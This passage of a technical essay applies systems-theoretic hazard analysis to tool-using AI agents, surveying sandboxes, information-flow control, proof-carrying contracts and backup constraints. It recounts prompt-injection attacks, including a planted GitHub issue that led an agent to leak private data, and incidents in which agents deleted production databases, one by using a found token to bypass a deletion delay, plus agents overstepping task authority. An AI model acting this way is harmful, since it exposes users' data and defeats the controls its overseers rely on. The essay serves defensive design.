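Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules in four tiers:

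- The blocklist contains what the software always refuses, such as passing private data to the email tool.
- The mustlist contains what has to happen, such as the emails after an update.
- The allowlist contains what can go ahead without a question, such as the first notice to each attendee.
- Confirmation is for cases that the user has to decide, such as whether an email may include something private.

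Developers can choose how strict to make the policy, but some choices conflict with other rules. The most cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues mention blocks all emails once the agent has listed the events. But the agent has to list the events to find a scheduling conflict, and the mustlist requires an email after the update. The agent could therefore never reschedule a meeting without breaking a rule. Thomas's check for conflicts would catch this. The developers could instead hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes, or allow only emails that follow an approved template.

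The rules also rely on the capability, confidentiality and trust labels that Doshi and colleagues want every tool to have. A label can indicate uncertainty. For example, if a tool cannot determine whether an event's title contains personal information, the software prompts the user.

To test the idea, they described the agent and its rules in Alloy, a modelling language based on logic. Alloy's analyzer examines every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

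This check doesn't cover sequences beyond the limit, and it assumes the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues did not build a running system, but they plan to build the software that would intercept tool calls.

The privacy rule shows why Doshi and colleagues limit the method to agents with one task. "People who attend the event" works as a definition of who may know about a meeting, but not for an invoice or a medical record. A general assistant would need a separate definition for every kind of document it might handle.

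### Tracking where data came from

The privacy rule works only if the software can determine which data went into an email. A program could infer this from the text, but it might miss a hint about the appointment or block a harmless message. Information-flow control instead labels data at the source. Anything derived from several pieces of data gets a label at least as strict as each of their labels.

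One kind of label is the set of people who may read something. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. In the calendar example, only the user may read about the appointment, while the user and Bob may read about the meeting. Once the agent has read both entries, only the user may read what it writes. The software then stops the email to Bob even if it mentions only the meeting's new time.

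This problem is called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using teams of agents working on more than 9,000 abstract tasks. Strict labels spread less when agents could communicate directly and when only a few agents handled sensitive data, but no arrangement prevented the spread. The system therefore also needs a safe way to relax a label, such as asking the user.

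Hiding data from the agent until it needs them also helps. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called Fides that does this. When a tool returns untrusted text, such as the body of an email, Fides stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it. The planning model can pass that name to another tool, or have a separate model with no tools summarize the text. It can also read the text directly, but Fides then treats its later decisions as untrusted and blocks actions such as bank transfers.

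Costa and colleagues were mainly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, and ran the agents on GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
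| Basic agent, no limits | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with limits | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, with limits | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In separate runs, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without limits. After Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, none succeeded against either agent with limits. Fides recovered some of the lost usefulness everywhere except in travel, where the limits hardly affected the basic agent. Many of Fides's failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want. Other failures came from the model's poor use of the hidden data, and a better model, o1, raised the travel score from 41 to 68 percent.

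### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes it, one model writes a plan using only the user's request, and another model, which has no tools, reads the outside data. An interpreter tracks where data came from and checks every tool call in the plan before it runs. This suits a hazard analysis because analysts can inspect the tool calls before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. However, the planning model has to write code for outputs it has not seen, so developers must document the format of those outputs in advance, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains.

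*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents, but in an adapted rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. None of the 629 attacks on it succeeded. SecureClaw, a less restrictive system, completed 59 of the tasks and let few attacks through.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent did very little. In the tests for *MetaPermit* (2026), CaMeL resisted the attack but failed the user's task in 5,581 cases, and in 4,706 of those cases it made at most two tool calls. The result depends partly on whether the model can reliably write a valid program.

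*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like these are unfair to restricted agents. In practice, an agent without such limits has to ask a person before every action with serious consequences, but the benchmarks let it act without asking. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without human approval. With the model o3-mini, the basic agent finished 24.3 percent and Fides 50.1 percent. Their agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1 percent because it takes the rules into account when planning.

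Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their limits protect against attackers but not against a model's ordinary mistakes. The calendar agent's email and the maintenance agent's extra space were both ordinary mistakes, so these limits don't protect against them.

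### Rules for a robot and rules for code

Rules are much easier to write when actions have names. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested the same rule language on a household robot and a coding agent. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, before a money transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm.

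The robot's triggers include actions such as "pick", "throw" and "pour". One rule stops the robot from pouring water unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Without rules, the robot carried out between 0 and 79 percent of hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well they work on hazards that nobody had described.

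The coding agent had only one specific trigger, running Python, so the rules had to search each program's text for signs of danger. Their results were less consistent. In one category they flagged only 3 of the 25 programs the agent tried to run. In another they flagged all 24, but the reviewers judged every one harmless.

### When one of the tools runs programs

An agent might have nine narrow tools with complete UCA tables and a tenth that is a Python interpreter, which runs any code it receives. The agent may be able to use the interpreter to do everything the other nine tools do and much more. Listing the agent's possible actions would then mean listing every possible Python program.

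Letting an agent control a mouse causes a similar problem. Clicking a point on the screen could log in or delete data, depending on what is there. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). An average plan on AgentDojo had about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, but a plan for operating a computer needed about 41 calls and 40 branches to allow for everything the screen might show. The adapted agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. They also lacked CaMeL's rules about data, because those rules need tools with a fixed meaning, which a click does not have.

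An agent can write programs and still have a narrow interface. CaMeL's planner writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes, and the interpreter checks every tool call. The planner can write any number of programs, but they all act on the world through the same few tools.

A sandbox does something similar for ordinary programs. A sandboxed program can cause harm only by changing files, sending data over a network, or using a credential that another system accepts, whatever it calculates internally. The analyst can list these actions and state the context in which each is unsafe. For example, sending data to an outside address is unsafe if the program has read customer records and the recipient is not authorised to see them (M-3).

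These actions resemble the effect classes from the previous section, but nobody has to predict which class a command belongs to. The operating system handles each deletion and each connection when the program attempts it, so the sandbox can check the real action. If the maintenance agent can change files only in `/data/tmp`, the command with the extra space can empty that folder but can't change the rest of `/data`.

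A file monitor can't detect which records a query deletes, so the database needs a separate limit. The company could give the agent a database account that can read table sizes but can't delete anything from the tables.

Fixed limits of this kind are often too loose or too tight. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that a sandbox that permits email also permits emailing sensitive data. Fetching a web page is usually harmless, but not if the address contains a secret.

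In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) therefore combined a sandbox with information-flow control. Their shell, also called Flowsh, records which files and network sites a command reads and combines their labels. It keeps file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the rules allow it and otherwise asks the user. It has to check network requests before sending them, because they can't be undone. Every request counts as an action, even one that only reads a page. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki.

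Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes, using the model GPT-6.2 Sol. The lax sandbox allowed everything. The standard one protected important configuration files and allowed network access only to common sites. The strict one made files read-only and allowed network access only to software repositories. Each agent attempted 17 office tasks and the 89 shell tasks of Terminal-Bench three times. For the attacks, they assumed that an attacker whose text reached the model could dictate everything the model wrote, which is close to STPA's assumption of a worst-case environment.

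| Setup | Office tasks completed, no human approval | Attacks that succeeded, no human approval | Shell tasks completed, no human approval | Approval requests per completed shell task, with a human approver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 100% | 77.9% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% | 64.8% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% | 2.2% | 0 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% | 61.8% | 0.4 |

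When a person could approve exceptions, Flowsh completed 88.2 percent of the office tasks and 67.8 percent of the shell tasks. It took 17 to 34 percent longer than the lax sandbox. When a command ends, Flowsh also stops every process the command started, so the agent can't leave behind a running program that no analyst knows about. Flowsh failed 21 of the 267 attempts at shell tasks because they needed something to keep running in the background.

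These rules cover secrets and protected files, and they are strictest when the agent has read something untrusted. If a trusted engineer asks the agent to delete `/data/old`, the tested rules would probably allow it, even if an accountant still needs the folder.

### Making the agent prove that an action is safe

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997, the supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and the recipient's computer checks each step of the proof before running the program. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle, because the computer doesn't have to work out for itself whether the program is safe.

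Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply this to individual tool calls. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may spend at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The software that checks the proofs also works out what the agent has to prove. Leaving out some details, the agent must prove the following about a call with input *i* in the current state *s*:

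> For every state *s′*, if D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) then C(*s′*).

D is a model of the tool, and D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) means that the system could be in state *s′* during or after the call. C(*s′*) means that *s′* obeys the contract. Suppose the agent has spent 900 euros and wants to book a room for at most 260. Under the model, its total spending can't exceed 1,160 euros, so the budget part of the proof is simple arithmetic. If the agent can't see the whole current state, the proof has to cover every state consistent with what it can see. The agent must also show that the model covers the call, because otherwise the statement would be true merely because there is no *s′* to check.

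If the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, the statement is false, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't happen. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every agent, including a malicious one, as long as the tool models are accurate and the agent can act only through the checked tools.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a simpler variant that relies more on the checker. The agent only states its intended action in a strict format, and a program called a solver tests that action against rules people have written.

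People used to have to write formal proofs by hand, so demanding one for every action was impractical. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is removing this obstacle, because language models now find formal proofs at scale and checking them is still easy. They cite a 2026 project that used a language model to develop a substantial proof that a compiler works correctly. An agent can now plausibly write its own proofs as it works, much as it writes tests for its code.

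Proofs can also cover the software that enforces the limits. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data, and built an agent on an interpreter whose security properties they proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with policy checks turned off. Turning them on halved CaMeL's score.

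People still have to decide what the rule should be, and making proofs easier doesn't help if the rule is wrong. The travel agent can prove that a hotel has a recorded rating of 7, but a model produces that rating from photos and reviews. The maintenance agent could prove that a script deletes only files in `/data/old`, but to prove that nobody needs those files, it would need a model that includes the accountant's plans.

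### How much generality to give up

Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy and usefulness in exchange for guarantees. They argue mainly that safeguards based on AI models, such as a second model that screens the agent's tool calls, make harm less likely but cannot rule it out. For customer data or medical records, even a small risk may be unacceptable. They add that asking a person to approve each action works badly when there are many requests. Kim and colleagues report that Anthropic found users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93 percent of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. A narrow agent can make fewer approval requests, so each one is more likely to get a careful answer. Doshi and colleagues suggest that using no agent may be best for the most dangerous work.

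The argument for generality is that nobody can predict which tools the next job will need. In the strict sandbox, for example, only 6 of 267 attempts at shell tasks succeeded. Each new tool also needs its own analysis, and a company that has to build and analyze one for every job loses much of the benefit of having an agent. Asking people to approve exceptions does not fully solve the problem. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a system of limits on delegated authority still lost 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo with simulated human approval.

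How much a company gives up depends heavily on which kinds of data the agent has to read. Without human approval, Flowsh completed all 24 attempts at office tasks that involved only confidential data, only untrusted data, or neither. It completed 6 of 27 attempts when a task required both confidential and untrusted data. A company can therefore keep an agent fairly general if it divides the work so that no single agent needs both kinds. For example, one agent could read suppliers' web pages while the maintenance agent, which can see customer records, reads nothing from outside the company.

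## Can safety constraints be stated on the controlled process instead of on the agent?

Action classes and narrow interfaces both constrain what the agent does. A company can instead constrain the state of whatever the agent acts on, such as a server and its data, regardless of which actions the agent takes. STPA suits these constraints because it already defines hazards as states of the system.

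Compare two ways of stating the same worry about the maintenance agent:

- The agent deletes the customer database.
- No restorable copy of the customer data less than one hour old exists.

A constraint that forbids the agent from deleting records covers only one action by one controller. A constraint on the records themselves also covers a script that keeps running after the agent's session ends, an engineer who types the wrong command, a disk that fails, and an agent that overwrites every record with blanks without deleting any. Leveson and Thomas keep components out of hazards because an analyst who starts from one cause can easily overlook the others.

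The analyst inverts the hazard to get the constraint that a restorable copy of the customer data less than one hour old must exist at all times. Leveson and Thomas also recommend a constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway. Here it might require someone to detect that the newest copy is too old and to stop risky work on the server until there is a new one. Neither constraint should prescribe a solution, so the company can choose how to make its copies. A second server that mirrors the first would not be enough, because it would repeat every deletion immediately.

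Besides limiting the age of the newest copy, the company has to decide how long to keep older ones. If it keeps only the newest, then an hour after the agent damages some records, the copy contains the same damage. If it keeps copies for a year, and they include files such as `/data/old`, the accountant can get the deleted records back. This works even if nobody knew beforehand that the accountant needed the records, a fact nobody could have learned by checking the command.

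### Eight hazards for a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. The table gives them in shortened form, with a judgement of how far each one is a checkable state.

| Hazard | What it describes | Can someone check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H-1: The agent has more permissions than its task requires. | The agent's access | The permissions, yes. What the task requires is a judgement. |
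| H-2: Agent output enters use without effective independent verification. | The codebase and its history | Yes, if each change has a review record, though a record doesn't prove that the review was effective. |
| H-3: Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before people see it. | The feedback channels | Yes, from the design of the monitoring system. |
| H-4: Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities. | A relation between safeguards and model | Only in part, through testing. |
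| H-5: The agent has a problem beyond its validated range. | The assigned task | Only if the company has written down that range. |
| H-6: The agent works faster than overseers can detect and intervene. | Two speeds | Yes, by timing both. |
| H-7: The agent has influenced its own evaluation, monitoring or training data. | The history of those materials | Only with records of who changed what. |
| H-8: Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. | The deployed system | Yes, by attempting a rollback. |

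None of the eight hazards mentions a specific command, so they apply equally to a shell command, a script or a new trick. But if the controlled process is the company's codebase, as it is in the control structure, only H-2 and H-8 describe it directly, and the others mostly describe the safeguards around it. H-4 works least well as a description of a process state, because two competent engineers could examine the same company and disagree about whether it holds.

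H-8 comes closest to the rule about backups. Its constraint forbids dependencies that would prevent a rollback or an emergency shutdown at any point during operation. If such a dependency appears, the company must restore its ability to roll back and shut down before the agent continues any safety-relevant work.

### The requirement in symbols

Let *x* be the current state of the process, *a* the agent's action, and *w* a disturbance, which is anything else that affects the process, such as a disk failure. The next state is then

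> *x′* = *f*(*x*, *a*, *w*),

where *f* describes how the process responds. Let *S* be the set of safe states. The requirement is that whenever *x* is in *S*, *x′* is also in *S*, for every permitted action *a* and every disturbance *w* that the engineers have decided to allow for. A process that starts in *S* then stays there, because each step leads to another state in *S*.

The phrase "every permitted action" seems to make an endless list necessary again. If the agent may run any shell command, checking the requirement directly means determining what every possible program would do to the server, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for that.

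The company can avoid this work by arranging the process so that the important part of the state does not depend on *a*. Let *b* stand for the backup copies that already exist. If the agent has no way to reach the system that stores them, then

> *b′* = *g*(*b*, *w*),

and the action has dropped out of the equation. Engineers still have to study how fires, faulty disks and errors in the backup software affect the copies, but they don't have to study the agent's programs. This does rely on an interface constraint. However, the constraint only has to keep the agent out of one place, which is much easier than listing everything it may do elsewhere.

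### Some allowed states are already lost

The set of all states in which nothing has gone wrong yet is too large to use as *S*, because in some of them failure can no longer be avoided. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time.

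A car's stopping distance is *v*²/(2*c*), where *v* is its speed and *c* is its braking deceleration. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop. When the car is two feet from the wall, its highest safe speed is about 7 miles per hour.

Engineers therefore distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The safe set contains only the states from which some available series of actions keeps the process inside the constraint set from then on. The requirement above should use the safe set.

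The customer database has lost states too. Suppose making and testing a copy takes 15 minutes. If the newest copy is 50 minutes old, the one-hour rule still holds, but a copy started now will not be ready until the existing one is 65 minutes old. The backup program must therefore start before the newest copy is 45 minutes old, or 30 minutes old if the company wants to allow for one failed attempt.

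Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested a similar problem with a shopping agent. The agent had to get a cart below $50 before checkout and had time to remove at most five items. If the cart would still cost more than $50 without its five most expensive items, the agent could no longer succeed, even before it reached checkout. In one run, a small language model started with a cart it could have brought below $50, but it removed cheap items first and ended up over budget.

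### Stepping in before the boundary

A safety filter sits between a controller and the process and overrides actions that would take the process out of the safe set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter as a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the process safe, and a rule for when and how to intervene. In the Simplex architecture, a simple version, the main controller runs freely until the monitor finds the process close to the edge of the safe set. A switch then hands control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified.

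Hobbs and colleagues describe such a rescue. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a tight turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, an automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft was then less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

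The system's response didn't depend on why the pilot had failed to pull up. Similarly, a filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the main controller, so engineers don't have to verify the filter again when a company switches AI models. They do have to verify it again if the process changes.

A filter works only if someone can measure the state, a safe fallback exists, and detection and intervention are both complete before the damage occurs.

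Many AI guardrails can only refuse or stop. Pandya and colleagues compared several guardrails for a language model that steered a simulated car. A monitor that could only stop the model had the lowest failure rate, but this was partly because the simulation ended whenever it refused, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The monitor also checked only one move ahead, so when the researchers paired it with a good recovery policy, it often flagged danger too late for the policy to help. They trained their own guardrail on the outcomes of whole journeys. When it steered throughout, it reached the goal on 77.3 percent of journeys and failed on 18.8 percent. It did much better than the general-purpose models they tested, but it is a learned approximation and provides no guarantees.

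*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a filter for tool-using agents and tests it in a small simulated file system. The filter represents the situation as a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there and whether someone has confirmed the change. The filter's designers use logs of normal work to calculate an upper limit on the probability that any agent behind the filter reaches an irreversible harmful state within a fixed number of steps, then forbid actions until that limit is low enough. If an action is too rare in the logs, they assume the worst of its possible outcomes.

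A scripted agent and six setups of small language models each attempted 150 tasks, some of which included a prompt injection. The worst performer caused harm in 84.7 percent of its tasks without the filter, while none of the 1,050 attempts with the filter caused harm.

Engineers must still give this filter a fixed list of tool-call types and the possible outcomes of each. The type or the facts must also capture everything that matters about a call, such as the path of a deleted file. If "run a shell command" were one type, its outcome would depend on the text the agent wrote, so logs from a careful agent couldn't be used to predict the outcomes of a reckless agent's commands. Tests can show that the chosen facts are inadequate, but passing them doesn't prove that the facts are sufficient.

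Baheri and Wei also assume that the agent can always stop safely and hand control to a person. This isn't true of the maintenance agent when the disk is nearly full. If it stops and no engineer responds, the disk fills and customers lose access to the database (M-2). A better fallback would be a small, verified program that moves old logs to another disk and then calls an engineer.

### How a course platform lost its database

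Whether a restorable copy exists is harder to measure than it sounds, as Alexey Grigorev found when he dropped his production database in February 2026. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online data engineering courses, and described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with the help of the coding agent Claude Code. He used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description and records the resources it manages in a state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice.

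Grigorev was working on a new computer and had left the Terraform state file on the old one. According to Fortune (2026), this small setup mistake was the root cause. Without the file, Terraform treated the cloud as empty and began to create everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer. He did not notice that the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.

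The agent then proposed to finish the cleanup with `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the servers and network around it. Before the agent replaced the state file, the same command would have deleted only duplicates. An analyst could have written a UCA for this, but only if they had first thought of the possibility that the file might be replaced.

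Grigorev expected to restore the backup from 2 a.m. The event log showed that AWS had made it, but deleting the database had also deleted its automatic backups. AWS support staff found a copy that customers can't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table.

This constraint would have prevented most of the loss: "A copy of the course data, less than 24 hours old and successfully restored in a test, exists outside everything that `terraform destroy` can delete." Grigorev could have started to restore the data that night, without depending on a copy he didn't know about. The command would still have run, and the site would still have gone offline. He would also have lost the work students submitted after 2 a.m. Preventing that would take a stricter age limit.

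Grigorev's new safeguards come close to this constraint. He keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night a program tests whether the latest automatic backup can be restored by building a new database from it and running a query. He also turned on deletion protection, although someone with the right permissions can turn it off. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had kept a single AWS account to avoid extra work, so an agent with full rights to that account could probably still reach the backups. Grigorev reduces this risk by no longer letting agents run Terraform commands.

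### Responding faster than the damage

If an agent deletes records at a steady rate, the number lost before anyone stops it is

> records lost = deletion rate × (detection time + intervention time).

If the company loses 1,000 records per second and the total response time is 30 seconds, it loses 30,000 records. Carlucci and colleagues found that when AI companies specify how soon a person reviews a flagged session, the review comes about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. At the same rate, the company would lose 1.8 million records in 30 minutes.

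A quicker response often won't be enough. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), so a response after 30 seconds would have come too late.

The company can slow the agent down instead. To lose no more than 1,000 records in 30 seconds, it would have to limit deletions to about 33 per second. The constraint that Carlucci and colleagues derive from H-6 allows the company to do this or to hold back the agent's output until oversight catches up.

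Delaying the deletion itself is more effective. If records remain recoverable for 48 hours after a delete command, a response that takes 30 seconds, or even 30 minutes, is soon enough to restore them. The hosting company Railway, which stored the PocketOS database, already had such a delay, but only for deletions through its website. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the customer's computer and sent the delete command directly to Railway's API, where it took effect immediately. Railway had protected one way of deleting the data rather than the data itself. It later recovered the database, applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion, and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

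If the maintenance agent delays a deletion, the files still take up space, so the disk stays nearly full for another 48 hours and the engineer's problem remains unsolved. The company could move the files to a cheaper disk for those two days.

If the company relies on backups instead of a delay, restoring one loses whatever customers added or changed after that copy was made, which is at most an hour of data if the copy is less than an hour old. Someone also has to notice the damage before the company discards the last good copy, so the company needs to keep older copies to recover from damage that is slow and hard to notice.

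### Harms that a backup cannot repair

Backups don't help with M-3, the hazard that unauthorised people can read customer records, because no later change to the server can undo someone having read them. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes helps a little. But *Tools Give Models Hands* (petermccannstrain) points out that after an email has gone, the sender can only follow it with a correction.

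The company can still choose an earlier state in the chain of events. For example, it could require that customer records on the server be readable only with a key the agent doesn't have. The maintenance agent only needs to know how much space the records take up, so it could still do most of its work. An agent that answers customers' questions would need to read the records, so the company would have to go back to checking each message before it leaves.

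Other states, such as the wrong records that M-1 includes, are hard to define. If an agent replaces 200 customers' addresses with incorrect ones that look valid, the number of records stays the same. Pandya and colleagues could measure the shopping agent's distance to failure by subtracting the cart's total from the budget, but a wrong address has no similar measure. People's beliefs can also be part of the process's state, and they are even harder to measure.

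Constraints can also conflict. The longer a company keeps old copies, the more it can repair, but each copy is another place records can leak from. Canadian privacy law, as petermccannstrain notes, allows organizations to keep personal information only as long as its purpose requires. The company therefore needs a maximum time for keeping copies as well as a minimum.

### Who has to keep the constraint?

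A constraint on the process doesn't specify who must enforce it. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, write many of their constraints in the form "the system must detect" something and then correct it. Their review of public documents from AI companies suggests that this gap exists in practice. They found nobody named as responsible for four control actions, including pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops. They also found that the documents describe access controls, command allowlists and sandboxes without specifying who writes and updates their rules. The companies may have assigned this work internally without saying so publicly.

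A delay has the same weakness. As petermccannstrain argues, a delayed deletion still happens, so the delay helps only if someone is watching. Limiting the agent's authority also moves that authority elsewhere. If only the backup program can delete old copies, then an attacker who takes over the backup program can delete them all.

This move does make the analysis easier, though. The backup program is a controller with two commands, and an analyst can fill in its UCA table as completely as the one for the train door:

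| Command | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make and test a copy | The newest tested copy is 45 minutes old, and the program starts no new one (M-1). | The database is so busy that copying would block customers (M-2). | The program tests the copy before it has finished writing it (M-1). | The program stops copying before it reaches the last table (M-1). |
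| Delete an old copy | The backup disk is full, so the next copy will fail (M-1). | The copy holds the only intact version of some records (M-1). | The program deletes the old copy before a newer one has passed its test (M-1). | Not applicable, if the command removes a copy in one step. |

The company also has to decide who to call when a test fails and what that person may shut down at night.

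## How do timing, order and duration apply when harmless steps combine into harm?

An agent's tool call can leave something running after it returns, and it can make a later call dangerous. Analysts tend to treat tool calls like the deletion of an old copy in the backup program's table, where duration is marked "not applicable" because the deletion takes a single step. The duration column in the coding agent's table was empty.

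### Commands that last and commands that don't

Leveson and Thomas call a command continuous if it lasts over time and discrete otherwise. A tool call looks discrete because the agent sends a request and the call ends when the result comes back.

For a discrete command, "not applicable" is safe only if another row covers the end of whatever the command started. When a flight crew switches off the brake unit, for example, the "power on" row covers the end of the period when the unit is off. An agent's list of tools may lack the matching command, such as when it has a tool that creates an access token (a string that works like a password) but none that cancels one. If the agent creates and cancels tokens through its shell, neither command has a row.

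Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to verify every "not applicable" entry. For a tool call, the analyst can ask what still exists after the call returns and which row of the table covers ending it.

### What a tool call leaves behind

The maintenance agent could leave several things behind while it frees disk space. The analyst can turn each into an ordinary UCA by stating the condition under which it should have ended. M-1 is again the loss of customer records, M-2 is an unreachable database, and M-3 is unauthorised access.

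| What lasts | Unsafe control action | Command that would end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A credential | The agent keeps a working token for the customer records after the cleanup has finished (M-3). | Cancel the token |
| A background job | The agent leaves a copying job running when customer traffic rises in the morning (M-2). | Stop the job |
| A lock, which stops other programs from changing a table | The agent holds a lock on the customer table after it has finished changing that table (M-2). | Release the lock |
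| A cancelled task | The agent continues to delete files after the engineer has cancelled the deletion (M-1). | Stop deleting |

The analyst could also write each entry as an omission, such as "does not release the lock when the change is finished". It doesn't matter which column the entry goes in, as long as it is listed.

The company can enforce some of these endings itself instead of relying on the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats time as one of the conditions that decide whether a principal may make a call, along with authority, task scope and limits on data. For example, a token can expire after an hour, so nobody has to trust the agent to cancel it. However, if the cleanup takes 70 minutes, the token expires partway through and the agent may leave files half moved. This is "stopped too soon", the other case in the fourth column.

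Safeguards that stop an agent create the same danger. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) warn in *AgentLTL* that ending a run mid-procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. They tested software that checked seven models' tool calls against rules and ended a run after repeated violations of the same rule. Three of the models followed their procedures less well with this software than with no enforcement. The tools only did arithmetic, so stopping early did no damage, but stopping a database migration halfway could. Anything that can stop the agent therefore needs its own entry in the list of unsafe control actions for stopping it too soon.

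Agents also carry on when they should have finished. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks with no attacker involved, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. One kind of violation was continuing or making new plans past the intended end of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this on 20 percent of the tasks and Llama 4 Maverick on 0.5 percent, though Llama succeeded on only 27 percent of its runs. These rates are a poor guide to everyday work because the researchers built the tasks to tempt the agents.

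### Reading, then publishing

The third column already includes commands in the wrong order, such as deleting old records before their backup has finished. An analyst finds that entry by asking what should come before a deletion. A harmful pair of commands is harder to find when each seems fine and neither obviously belongs before the other.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes such a case. GitHub is a website where developers keep code in public or private repositories. The researchers set up a demonstration account and connected an agent to it through GitHub's official Model Context Protocol server. Anyone can post a bug report on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions for AI agents.

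The account's owner then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open bug reports. The agent read the planted report, read the owner's private repositories, and put what it found into a proposed code change on the public repository. The leak included the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

The owner's account had permission to make all of these calls. The attack used no bug in GitHub's server (heise online, *Attack via GitHub MCP server*), and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes everything as "working as designed". The owner's software asks for confirmation of each call by default, but Invariant Labs note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching them.

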